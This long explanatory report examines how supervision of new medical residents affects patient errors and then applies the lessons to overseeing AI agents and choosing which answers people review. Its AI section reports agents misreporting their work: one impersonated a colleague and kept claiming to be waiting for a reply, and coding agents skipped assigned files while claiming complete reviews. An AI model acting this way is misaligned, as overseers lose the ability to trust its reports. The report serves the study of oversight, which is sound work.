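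Little research has examined whether supervision changes at the changeover. Of the 39 studies that Young and colleagues reviewed, only one reported whether it did. The reviewers knew of programs that put their "best" attending physicians on duty in July or changed their rounds to give new doctors more oversight, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Jen and colleagues say that some English hospitals arrange more senior cover in August and others don't. An obvious first step would be to compare the hours attendings spend with residents in May and in July, but none of these researchers measured them.

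Huckman and Barro offer some indirect evidence. If new residents caused deaths and nothing compensated, the hospitals with the most residents per bed should have had the largest July rise in mortality. Among major teaching hospitals, the rise was 0.172 percentage points in the third with the fewest residents per bed, 0.152 in the middle third and 0.054 in the top third. The last figure was not significantly different from zero.

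They then sorted the hospitals by the number of attendings per resident, the inverse of the supervision ratio. In the fifth of hospitals with the most attendings per resident, the death rate rose by 0.004 percentage points, compared with 0.150 in the others. This is the most direct evidence that having more supervisors protects patients from inexperienced staff, but it is not strong. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and not even at that level once they controlled for whether a magazine had ranked the hospital among the country's best, their rough measure of residents' ability. Comparing the top half or the top third with the rest also showed no significant difference. With three cutoffs tested, one could easily show a difference this large by chance.

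*The impact of academic calendar cycle on coronary artery bypass outcomes* reports that early in the academic year, bypass patients at teaching hospitals had about 2 percent higher odds of a complication but 10 percent lower odds of death. Among patients who had a complication, the odds of death were 14 percent lower. This is roughly what one would expect if newcomers made more mistakes and alert senior staff rescued the patients. But the increase in complications was tiny, and nobody recorded who treated them.

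Shah, Abreo and colleagues (2017), in *Is the “July Effect” Real?*, reviewed the errors reported at a children's hospital between May and September 2015. Riaz, Mitha and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the ‘January effect’ at a university hospital in Pakistan*, describe a study of this kind that found more reported errors involving residents in July, but no more harm from them. This too fits closer supervision, since a mistake that might have injured a patient becomes a near miss when a supervisor catches it. But the result would look the same if staff had reported more errors because they expected trouble.

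By contrast, Kerlin's randomized trial found no benefit from night intensivists, even between July and September. But only about a quarter of the patients were treated in those months, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

Attendings probably step in more in July, but the main reason to think so is that it would be strange if they didn't. The evidence that this prevents deaths is suggestive at best. A null July result should therefore not reassure anyone who plans to give new staff only the usual level of supervision.

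### Whether harm peaks later

The worst month could come in autumn, but only if supervisors ease off faster than the residents improve. In the invented hospital above, residents make fewer errors in October than in July, but more errors reach patients.

Shahin and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than two million births at American teaching hospitals in 2018. The odds of severe bleeding after birth were 5 percent higher from July to September than from January to June, and 7 percent higher from October to December. The researchers suggest that residents may have had more autonomy and less supervision by the last three months of the year.

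The two intervals largely overlap (2 to 10 percent and 4 to 12 percent), so there may be no later peak. The study also had no comparison hospitals and covered a single calendar year. If doctors diagnosed or recorded bleeding more often as 2018 went on, the figures would show the same steady increase.

At the hospital in Karachi that Riaz and colleagues studied, new trainees start in January. In some years, surgical infections peaked in the second quarter, and the team suggests that senior staff had become less vigilant by then. They also note that the second quarter is very hot in Pakistan and that warm weather is associated with such infections. Medication errors peaked in the second quarter in four of the six years, and heat is a less obvious explanation for those. But this was one hospital, its figures varied erratically, and the team found no consistent effect of the changeover.

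Huckman and Barro's monthly figures are better evidence, and they show no later peak. The excess in deaths was largest in July and August, somewhat smaller from September to December, and no longer significant by January to March. Huckman and Barro attribute the decline to residents learning on the job. Some hospitals may still relax supervision too early, which an average over hundreds of them would hide. The more useful finding for scheduling is that the excess lasted about six months. A hospital that supervises closely for only four weeks would stop well before its residents had caught up.

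### Replacing a known AI model with a new one

A company that moves its AI agents from one model to another goes through a similar changeover. All the agents can change on the same day, while the people overseeing them stay. The new model may well be more capable than the old one, so it is more like Haller's fifth-year trainees, who were skilled but new to the place, than like an intern. Some of what its overseers knew about where mistakes tend to occur also no longer applies.

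If null July results mean that inexperience does little harm, the company can keep its review coverage where it was. If they mean that supervisors compensated, it should review a larger share of the new model's work at first, and should not treat a month with few errors under heavier review as proof that the model is safe. Errors may also peak later, which is a reason to reduce the extra review in steps and check the error rate after each one, instead of ending it on a set date.

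Time alone is a weaker reason to relax supervision of a model than of a resident. Residents improve between July and October because they practice. A model will make the same kinds of mistakes in its sixth month as in its first if nobody retrains it or gives it new instructions or memory. The main improvement is that reviewers get to know those mistakes better.

Unlike a hospital, a company can also give the new model a random share of the tasks, leave the rest with the old one, and review both equally closely. At the invented hospital's June and July error rates, reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors would find 78 from the new model for every 60 from the old on the same number of tasks. As long as the new model's mistakes are no harder to spot, the company would see the 30 percent increase before moving all its work over.

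## Is it supervision or workload? Evidence from limits on working hours

The July studies examined changes in workers' experience. Researchers have also studied changes in residents' working hours, because American regulators have revised the limits several times since the 1980s. They wanted to find out whether tired doctors harm patients, but shorter hours usually change caseloads and handovers as well, and some of the new rules also changed supervision.

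### Libby Zion and the rules on hours

In March 1984, Libby Zion, an 18-year-old college student, went to New York Hospital with a fever and jerking movements. An intern and a second-year resident treated her and discussed the case with a senior physician by phone. They gave her meperidine, a painkiller that can react dangerously with the antidepressant she was taking. When she became agitated, the intern, who was covering dozens of other patients, ordered restraints and a sedative without coming back to examine her. She died the next morning.

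Her father, a journalist, blamed the residents' long hours, and most people who know the case remember it for their exhaustion. But supervision that night was on call and the intern had a heavy caseload, so either could have contributed as much as fatigue. A grand jury criticized both the supervision and the hours. In 1989, New York limited residents to 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch, and required closer supervision by senior doctors. Bertrand Bell, who chaired the committee behind the rules, later argued that supervision mattered more than hours.

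*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) cites an early study in which medical complications became more common after New York's rule took effect. Residents worked fewer hours but spent more of them covering for absent colleagues, whose patients they did not know. The study only compared the periods before and after the rule, so it could not separate the effect of shorter hours from the effect of more covering.

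In 2003, the ACGME introduced national limits for residents of 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch, with up to six more hours for certain duties. In 2011 it cut the maximum shift to 16 hours for first-year residents only, and in 2017 it again allowed 24 to 28 hours for all residents. Landrigan and colleagues point out that the 2011 limits came without money for extra staff or firm limits on caseload.

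The 2011 rules also changed supervision requirements, which complicates any comparison of the years before and after. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Research Briefs* describes an observational study of the 16-hour limit that found 34 percent fewer preventable adverse events and 63 percent fewer fatal errors. Either shorter shifts or closer supervision could explain these declines. The doctors also reported their own mistakes, so the figures depend on their memory and honesty.

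### A trial with a fourth intern

Lack of sleep almost certainly impairs doctors. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which sleep-deprived residents scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on a range of tests. That would put the average sleep-deprived resident below about 93 percent of rested colleagues. It is harder to establish whether shorter shifts make patients safer, because someone has to do the work that the rested doctor no longer does.

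Suppose three residents share a unit of 12 patients and each works 80 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so on average 1.4 residents are on duty, with 8.4 patients each. If each resident's week falls to 60 hours, an average of 1.1 are on duty, with 11.2 patients each. Hiring a fourth resident brings the caseload back to 8.4, but if the shifts are shorter, patients are still handed over more often.

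In a 2004 trial, Landrigan and colleagues compared two intern schedules in two ten-bed intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns took turns working through the night, in shifts of up to 34 hours. The other schedule added a fourth intern and split each long shift into two of about 16 hours at most. Interns on this schedule worked nearly 20 fewer hours a week and slept nearly an hour more each day. According to the rosters, the same number of interns were on duty at almost every hour under both schedules, so their caseload hardly changed.

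| Interns' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| Reached the patient without detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Harmed the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| Total | 136.0 | 100.1 |

Interns made 36 percent more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The reduction in harm on the shorter schedule could be due to chance, and the trial had only an 11 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent difference. Preventable injuries across the units, including those caused by other staff, were nearly identical under the two schedules. The observers also knew which schedule they were watching, and the team expected better results from shorter shifts.

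The first row of the table is the most informative about supervision. Colleagues caught nearly the same share of the interns' serious errors under both schedules, 52 percent on the traditional one and 55 percent on the other, so when tired interns made more errors, more got through. Colleagues caught one error when a senior resident walked in as an intern was about to drain fluid from the wrong side of a patient's chest. They caught another when a nurse stopped an order for ten times the right dose of a drug.

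### Two national trials that counted deaths

The FIRST trial ran in 117 surgical residency programs in 2014–2015. About half of the programs followed the 2011 rules on working hours, while the rest could ignore the limits on shift length and on time off between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1 percent died or had a serious complication in the flexible programs, compared with 9.0 percent in the others. The odds ratio was 0.96 (0.87 to 1.06), which met the trial's standard for noninferiority, meaning that outcomes in the flexible programs were not worse by more than a set margin.

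The FIRST team took this result as support for flexible hours, but an editorial described by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, took it as evidence that the 2011 limits were safe. Both readings are fair, because a trial that finds no difference between two rules gives no reason to prefer either on safety grounds. Landrigan and colleagues add that first-year surgical residents spend most of their time outside the operating room, so their tiredness may have little effect on surgical complications.

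A similar trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programs in 2015–2016. According to its protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the main outcome was the change in each program's 30-day death rate among Medicare patients. The rate fell from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in programs with flexible hours, and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in those that kept the 16-hour limit. The change was therefore about 0.4 percentage points worse in flexible programs, with a confidence interval reaching 0.93 points. The trialists had set 1 point as the largest acceptable disadvantage, so flexible hours met the trial's standard.

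Landrigan and Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who worked with him on the 2004 trial, argued in a letter to the journal that the later trial had too little statistical power. Landrigan and colleagues have since repeated the objection. The problem is serious because the margin is so wide. An increase of one percentage point on a death rate of about 12.5 percent means 8 percent more deaths, nearly twice the July rise that Huckman and Barro found in major teaching hospitals. In the hypothetical intensive care unit where thinner supervision led to 200 more serious errors, the death rate rose by only 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of this margin.

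In *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, Hopkins calculates that the margin would allow 2,646 additional deaths in the trial and nearly 80,000 a year nationwide. The national figure assumes about eight million comparable admissions a year, which seems too many because internal medicine interns treat only some of the country's patients. The trialists fixed the margin in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the data, and adjusting for patients' risk gave similar results. Neither fact makes an 8 percent increase in deaths acceptable.

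The trial may also have compared two fairly similar groups. Hopkins says that residents in both groups worked almost the same number of hours, and that few of the programs with flexible hours made much use of 28-hour shifts. In a 2019 news report, Emery quotes an editorial in which two doctors wrote that interns "do not sleep significantly more or less" under either schedule. The two doctors were confident that flexible hours do not raise mortality. Czeisler replied that the results do not prove it is safe to deprive doctors of sleep. Czeisler is right, because we can learn little about the effect of sleep from a trial in which both groups slept about the same amount.

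Pooling more studies does not help much. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies. The pooled randomized trials showed no significant effect of shorter shifts on deaths, with a risk ratio of 1.02 (1.00 to 1.05). Across all the studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, shorter shifts were associated with 16 percent lower odds of death. But the review used unadjusted figures, and many of the studies compared earlier years with later ones, when hospital care may have improved for other reasons. Without the studies that ran for more than five years, the link between shorter shifts and lower mortality disappeared outside surgery.

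### ROSTERS

In 2013, before either of the national trials began, Landrigan and Czeisler set out to repeat their 2004 result on a larger scale, but they found the opposite. Their trial, ROSTERS, whose method of counting errors was mentioned earlier, took place in six pediatric intensive care units with residents in their second year or beyond. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on one that rotated residents through day and night shifts of at most 16 hours. Units began in random order and had four months to settle into each schedule before the error count started.

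In some ways the shorter shifts worked as intended. Residents' average working week fell from 68.4 to 61.9 hours, and their weekly sleep rose from 49.1 to 52.9 hours. They slept less than four hours in 9 percent of 24-hour periods, compared with 25 percent before, and they did better on tests of alertness.

But they made serious errors more often with shorter shifts, at a rate of 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 with long ones, an increase of 23 percent. After adjustment for the hospital and the period, the relative risk was 1.53 (1.37 to 1.72). Observer bias probably doesn't explain the increase, because the team had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors.

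Caseload also changed. Landrigan and colleagues let each hospital decide how to staff the new schedule, and the average number of patients per resident rose 31 percent, from 6.7 to 8.8. The 2004 trial had avoided this increase by adding an intern.

| Change with shorter shifts | 2004 trial | ROSTERS |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | Nearly 20 fewer | 6.5 fewer |
| Sleep per day | Nearly an hour more | About half an hour more |
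| Caseload | About the same | 31% higher |
| Serious errors by the doctors on the new schedule | 26% lower | 23% higher (53% after adjustment) |
| Serious errors by other staff | About the same | About 50 to 60% higher |

The last figure for ROSTERS comes from subtracting the residents' errors from those of the whole unit, without adjusting for differences between hospitals. It is surprising because the trial changed only the residents' schedules. Overloaded residents may have passed work to others or kept nurses waiting for orders. Alternatively, something else may have changed in some units between the two periods, or the data collectors may have become better at finding errors. If so, part of the rise in residents' errors would not be due to their schedule or caseload.

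The results also varied widely between hospitals. With shorter shifts, the error rate was 5.9 times as high at one site, 2.4 times as high at another and 1.5 times as high at a third. The rate did not differ at two sites, and it fell by 76 percent at the sixth. The change of schedule alone probably doesn't explain such different results.

The published interval of 1.37 to 1.72 describes these six hospitals and is a much weaker guide to what would happen in a seventh. If we treat the six as a sample of hospitals and set the relative risk at the two unchanged sites to exactly 1, a rough calculation gives an average relative risk of 1.3, with an interval from about 0.4 to 4. Shorter shifts without extra staff could therefore raise or lower errors in the next hospital that tries them.

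### Does caseload explain the result?

The popular reading of ROSTERS, found in the Brigham and Women's Hospital news release *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, is that shorter shifts are good for patients as long as each resident does not have too many patients. In the release, Czeisler says that the new schedule halved medical errors once the team had adjusted for workload, and that a 25 percent increase on an already heavy caseload takes a unit to "a breaking point".

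That halving comes from one of three versions of the analysis. The team entered caseload into its model first as an exact number, then in four bands and then in three. The last column below divides the original relative risk of 1.53 by the adjusted one, which shows roughly by what factor the heavier caseload must have raised the risk if that version is right.

| How the model treats caseload | Relative risk of an error with shorter shifts | Implied effect of the heavier caseload on errors |
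|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.53 | |
| Exact number | 0.54 (0.35 to 0.85) | 2.8 times as many |
| Four bands | 0.74 | 2.1 times as many |
| Three bands | 1.32 | 1.2 times as many |

Shorter shifts nearly halve errors in the first adjusted version of the model but raise them by a third in the last, even after the adjustment for caseload. Landrigan and colleagues say that this spread suggests the model is unstable, and they call their findings on workload exploratory, but the news release omits these caveats.

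The version behind the claim of a halving also requires caseload to have a very large effect. Errors are counted per patient-day, so a larger caseload raises the rate only if each patient's care gets worse. For the figure of 0.54 to be right, about two more patients per resident must have nearly tripled the rate of serious errors per patient-day. This could happen in a unit already near its limit, but it is hard to believe as an average across six units.

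The model is unstable because it is fitted to very few data points. The team calculated one average caseload for each hospital under each schedule, which gives 12 numbers. The model also allows for permanent differences between hospitals, which leaves only six changes in caseload to compare with six changes in errors. The effect of the schedule, the effect of the period and a curve for the effect of caseload all have to be estimated from those six pairs. Observing more residents would have measured each hospital's error rate more precisely, but there would still have been only six hospitals.

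A simpler comparison is more persuasive. Errors rose only at the three hospitals that started with the heaviest caseloads, and fell only at the one that started with the lightest. If caseload were unrelated to the result, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 60.

But the team found this pattern after the fact. Czeisler says they spent a year going through the data to learn why the hospitals differed so much, and considered handovers before workload. If they had checked ten unrelated factors, at least one would have had about a 29 percent chance of lining up perfectly in one direction or the other. Landrigan and colleagues also cite evidence that safety may suffer when intensive care physicians have more than seven patients, but that evidence comes from the British study, which measured patients per intensivist, not per resident.

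Caseload is still the best single explanation for the difference between the two trials. The mechanism is obvious, and it fits the success of the 2004 trial, which added an intern, and the failure of ROSTERS, where caseloads rose. Caseload probably accounts for some of the increase in errors in ROSTERS. But the trials also differed in the residents' experience, the patients' ages and how much extra sleep the doctors got, and we can't tell from ROSTERS how much of the increase came from caseload.

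### More handovers

A doctor who takes over a patient may miss something that the previous doctor knew. In ROSTERS, the number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six hospitals, by about 25 percent according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. Landrigan and colleagues doubt that this caused the extra errors, because errors rose at only three of the hospitals. They also note that errors fell in the 2004 trial despite more handovers.

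These arguments make it unlikely that handovers explain everything, but additional handovers may still have done harm in units that managed them poorly. The team compared the hospitals' handover procedures and saw no obvious pattern, though what tired staff tell each other at 9 p.m. can differ from the written procedure. In the 2004 trial, staff never fully adopted the handover template that the team had designed, and night interns often did not know important details about the newest patients.

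Anesthesia provides more direct evidence, because one anesthesiologist sometimes replaces another during an operation. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined 14 studies with more than a million patients and reported that the pooled risk of death or complications was 44 percent higher with a handover (23 to 69 percent).

The pooled figure of 1.44 means little because the studies disagreed so much, with 97.6 percent of the variation between them beyond what chance would produce. It also looks too high. Zou and colleagues list adjusted results between 0.89 and 1.12 for six of the eight studies, so the average of all eight should be much closer to 1 than 1.44 is. They describe the pooled figure as adjusted, but it may rest partly on unadjusted results, which don't account for long and difficult operations being more likely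 to run past the end of a shift.

The only randomized trial among the 14 found no harm from handovers. Meersch and colleagues assigned 1,772 patients in Germany to have the same anesthesiologist throughout or a complete change of anesthesiologist during the operation. The odds ratio for death, readmission or a serious complication was 0.89 with a handover (0.72 to 1.10). FIRST is consistent with this result. In programs that kept the 2011 limits, 46 percent of residents reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32 percent in the flexible programs, but patients did equally well in both.

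This evidence suggests that the average handover between qualified anesthesiologists does little harm. Handovers between residents on a ward may be riskier, because residents are less experienced and may hand over many patients at once. Zou and colleagues cite evidence that a standard handover procedure can reduce medical errors by 23 percent, which would be impossible if ordinary handovers were harmless.

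One study in the review, by Saager and colleagues, also separated handovers between supervisors from handovers between the people they supervise. It covered 135,810 operations in the United States. A change of attending was associated with 7 percent higher odds of death or a major complication, and so was a change of resident or nurse. These increases are small enough that differences between patients could explain them. If they are real, replacing the supervisor partway through a task is as risky as replacing the worker.

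### What happened to the supervision ratio

None of these trials was designed to vary the number of residents per supervisor, and none reports it. But for the two trials that counted errors, we can work out roughly which way that ratio moved.

In ROSTERS, the months with shorter shifts had slightly more patients but many more patients per resident, which implies that roughly a fifth fewer residents were on duty at a time. If the number of attendings stayed the same, an attending who had supervised five residents now supervised four, so the supervision ratio improved even though errors rose. In the 2004 trial, one unit went from three interns to four while keeping three senior residents. Errors fell even though, on paper, each senior resident had more interns to supervise.

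Workload and sleep explain the differences in errors in these trials. In ROSTERS, the missing residents left more work for the others. In the 2004 trial, the fourth intern let everyone sleep more, while the number of interns on duty at any hour hardly changed. Comparing only ratios and errors would wrongly suggest that supervisors should cover more people. A useful record of supervision therefore has to count who is on duty each hour and how many patients each of them has.

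Supervision that nobody measured may also have affected the results. Landrigan and colleagues list differences in how well attendings supervised as one possible reason the six hospitals' results diverged. Hopkins argues that an intern's orders pass through senior residents, attendings, pharmacists and nurses, so shift length should have little effect on deaths. If so, the null results in FIRST and iCOMPARE partly reflect the amount of checking in those hospitals. A hospital that reduced this checking could not rely on either trial to show that long or short shifts were safe there.

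A trial of the ratio of residents to attendings would change only the number of attendings, keeping the residents, their patients and their shifts the same, while outside observers counted errors. The closest so far is Kerlin's trial of night intensivists, but it changed whether an attending was present as well as how many were available, and it counted deaths instead of errors.

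## Does the worker ask for help in time?

An attending on call can protect a patient only if the resident notices the problem, decides to phone, and describes it accurately. If the resident succeeds at each step nine times in ten, the attending gives well-informed advice on about 73 percent of problems. For the rest, the resident treats the patient alone or the attending relies on an inaccurate description.

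The first two views differ on how often residents report dangerous problems. An attending on call is enough if residents report nearly all of them. But if they report only half, the other half go unsupervised however many attendings are on call, and attendings would need to look for problems without being asked. Kerlin's trial of night intensivists can't show which view is right, because it did not leave residents to decide when to call.

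### Why trainees put off calling

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, observed teams on general wards and in emergency departments at three Canadian teaching hospitals for 216 hours. They also held 36 long interviews, using videotaped cases to draw out motives people rarely state. When deciding whether to ask for help, trainees considered how serious the question was and whether it fell within their role, but also whether the supervisor was approachable and how asking would affect their own evaluation. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, damaged their credibility. So they prepared a case for why the question mattered, made a plan before asking, chose carefully whom to ask, and waited for a good moment.

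Some of these habits are useful, since a resident who phones with a plan has at least thought about the problem. Saving questions for a good moment is riskier because the patient may get worse in the meantime. It could also make thin supervision more harmful than waiting times suggest, because an attending with eight residents has fewer such moments than one with four, and some questions may never be asked.

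A companion paper, *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009), traces the reluctance to trainees' wish to see themselves as real doctors, heavy workloads and constant evaluation. It suggests that supervisors should involve trainees when seeking help themselves. Interviews like these show that the motives exist, but not how many calls for help they prevent.

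*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a research review, adds that supervisors discourage calls by being intolerant or complaining about earlier ones. This may be true only when the need to call is unclear, since a resident would probably phone about an obvious emergency even if the attending were bad-tempered.

### A card that tells residents when to call

Surgical residents at four Harvard teaching hospitals often did not tell their supervising doctors, the attendings, about critical events. For *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009), researchers asked residents about critical events on a fixed list, which included cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. Residents had not told an attending about 26 of the 80 events. They said that attendings were receptive when called, but they considered a call unnecessary for safe care in 61 of the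 80 events. Attendings changed the plan in 18 of the 54 events that residents did discuss with them.

The figures don't prove that residents misjudged when they needed help. Residents considered a call necessary in 19 events and attendings changed the plan in 18, so the two groups could be almost the same events. If attendings would also have changed the plan in a third of the 26 unreported events, about nine patients missed a change of plan. The true number may be lower, because residents presumably left the simpler events unreported.

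The weekend results are more worrying because attendings visited their patients on only 42 percent of the weekend days sampled, yet changed the resident's management in 46 percent of those visits. Many of those changes might not have happened if the attending had waited for the resident to call.

The four hospitals then gave residents a pocket card of events that require a call to the attending at any hour. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* lists triggers including an unplanned blood transfusion, a major wound complication, and any medication error that needs treatment. A trainee's own concern is also enough, as is a nurse's request that the resident call, so the decision no longer rests with the resident alone. CRICO, the malpractice insurer that brought the hospitals together, sums up the card's message as "if you have to check the card, call the attending".

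Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues (2010), in *A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns*, repeated the audit after the change. Residents failed to report 1 of 47 critical events (2 percent), compared with 33 percent before. With so few events, the true share could be as high as 11 percent, which would still be a large improvement. Attendings changed the plan in about a third of cases, much as they had before, which suggests that the rule did not lead to many pointless calls.

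The study compared results before and after the change, with no comparison hospitals. Much of the information came from the residents, who by the second audit carried a card telling them what they should have done. The team measured calls and visits, not injuries. Even so, the drop is too large to be chance, and a card costs almost nothing. An editorial described by AHRQ PSNet stresses how much hospitals can gain just by stating clearly what they expect.

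### Bringing the supervisor closer

In July 2010, a 570-bed teaching hospital began keeping an attending in the building overnight to make it easier for residents to call for help. *Effects of increased overnight supervision on resident education, decision‐making, and autonomy* (2012) reports what residents said before and after the change. The first two rows of the table use a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the others use 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

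| Residents' answers | Attending at home | Attending in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the attending when a patient has an adverse event | 2.51 | 3.25 |
| Contact the attending before starting drugs to raise blood pressure | 1.52 | 2.40 |
| Don't call for fear of waking the attending | 3.26 | 2.72 |
| Don't call for fear of revealing gaps in knowledge | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Don't call because it won't change the outcome | 3.26 | 3.21 |

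Having the attending nearby made residents less afraid of waking someone, but did not change their fear of looking ignorant or their belief that a call would be useless. Some of the extra contact came from a rule that the night attending had to see every new intensive care patient within two hours. The answers rely on residents' memories, and only about half of the residents replied.

West Virginia University Hospital made a similar change in 2018, when it moved its on-call critical care fellow from home into the unit. *Transition to an In-House Night Float System for Critical Care Fellows* (Chapman, Badami and colleagues, 2021) reports that residents felt much better supported. But only 12 residents answered the first survey and 13 the second, and the team compared the later ratings with the scale's neutral midpoint instead of with the earlier ratings. Of 150 patients in each period, 22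 died before the change and 21 after it, far too few deaths to detect a realistic effect. Procedures on the night of admission roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.38 per patient. The fellow may have done procedures that residents alone would have left until morning, but nobody knows whether patients benefited.

Even when a resident calls for help, a phone call may not be enough. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012), in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, randomly assigned 54 residents to treat a simulated emergency with a supervising fellow who was at the bedside, immediately available, or distant. Fellows often took control wherever they were, but distant fellows knew only what the resident told them. When the resident misread the patient's condition, the distant fellow made worse decisions too. The published analysis describes these conversations but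 doesn't count errors, so we can't use it to estimate how often remote supervision fails this way.

Attendings can check on patients without relying on the resident to notice that something is wrong. One way is to read patients' electronic records remotely, as 57 of 59 attendings did in a University of Chicago survey described by Farnan and Martin (2018) in *Clinical Supervision and the Learning Environment*. Ninety-two percent had found information that the team had not passed on, and a quarter found some at least three times a week. Farnan and Martin also suggest that the attending and resident agree to talk at a fixed time, such as 10 p.m., and that the attending phone if the resident forgets.

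### Errors the worker does not notice

Malpractice claims link some injuries directly to a worker's failure to call a supervisor. In *Patterns of Communication Breakdowns Resulting in Injury to Surgical Patients*, Greenberg, Regenbogen and colleagues (2007) had surgeons review 444 claims and found 60 in which a communication breakdown harmed the patient. The two most common kinds of breakdown were residents failing to tell the attending about a critical event and failed handovers between attendings.

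In *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (2007), Singh, Thomas and colleagues studied 240 harmful errors in which trainees played an important part. Lack of supervision contributed to 54 percent of them, compared with 7 percent of errors by other staff. The gap is partly inevitable because fully trained doctors usually have no supervisor. The reviewers faulted the attending in most of the supervision failures, but their categories do not show how many of those attendings were never called. In *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* (2019), Myers, Gartland and colleagues found inadequate supervision in 24 percent of a later set of 581 claims. The lower figure could reflect better supervision or a different way of classifying claims. Neither figure is a rate, since claims cover only injuries that led to a demand for money.

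Singh and colleagues' findings about judgment matter more for on-call supervision. Errors of judgment contributed to 72 percent of the trainee cases, and when trainees lacked skill or knowledge, it was most often in diagnosis. One surgical resident missed a bile leak after an abdominal operation. A resident who is confident in the wrong diagnosis sees no reason to phone, and nothing on the Harvard card would prompt a call until the patient became visibly worse. Mandatory-call rules help much less with mistakes that residents don't know they are making than with problems they recognize but keep to themselves.

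### Whether AI agents notice and report problems

Fear of embarrassment need not stop an AI agent from asking for help, but failing to notice a problem can. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns saying it was waiting for a reply, and never reported a problem.

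Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence of the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response fixed the mistake.

These figures exaggerate how badly agents handle their mistakes, because the sample contains only failures and excludes runs in which an agent caught its error and recovered. The systems are also older than today's, and an AI model did the annotation. But the pattern resembles the missed diagnoses in the malpractice claims, where the information was often available and the worker drew the wrong conclusion from it.

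Agents usually report obvious errors, but they report subtle errors and their own omissions less reliably. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately made agents' tools malfunction. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. In another study they cite, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68 percent of runs. In four-fifths of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so an overseer who relied on their reports would not have known about the skipped files.

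Companies can create an equivalent of the Harvard card by having software block a payment or a deletion until a person approves it. Many also limit how many steps an agent can take alone. Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed systems and found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These stops work even if the agent hasn't noticed a problem, but they take up the person's time even when nothing is wrong.

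### Using an agent's confidence to decide what to check

Another option is to have the agent state its confidence in each answer and send only the doubtful ones to a person. An agent's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. For choosing which answers to send, it matters more that the agent states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right 73 percent of the time and always states 73 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. If an agent instead states 95 percent for every correct answer and 90 percent for every wrong one, it is poorly calibrated, but a reviewer can catch every error by checking only the answers marked 90 percent.

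*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company. Each system answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a human reviewer, who the researchers assumed would get 90 percent of them right. They used half the cases to choose the level, aiming for 76 percent correct overall, and tested it on the other half.

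| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Share of answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated share correct after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Implied error rate in the answers nobody reviewed | about 22% | about 16% |

The second row shows the chance that the system was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed very different amounts of human work, and the one that needed less also ended up more accurate.

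Both systems exceeded the target because the team built in a safety margin and aimed for 81 percent on the first half of the cases. Reviewers picking answers at random would have had to check nearly half of them to reach 81 percent with either system. Compared with random picking, using stated confidence to choose which answers to check reduced the share reviewers had to check by about 19 percentage points with Sonnet 5 and about 9 with GPT-5.4.

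The size of the gap between the two is less certain, because a rough calculation suggests that the difference between 0.681 and 0.601 is about as large as chance could produce in 375 cases. The share of work that needs review can also jump, because some systems use only a few levels of confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the most informative of all 16 systems, yet people had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's answers and only 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. The nearest usable cutoff for Qwen sent far more answers to reviewers than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which stated only five levels of confidence, met the target only if a person reviewed everything.

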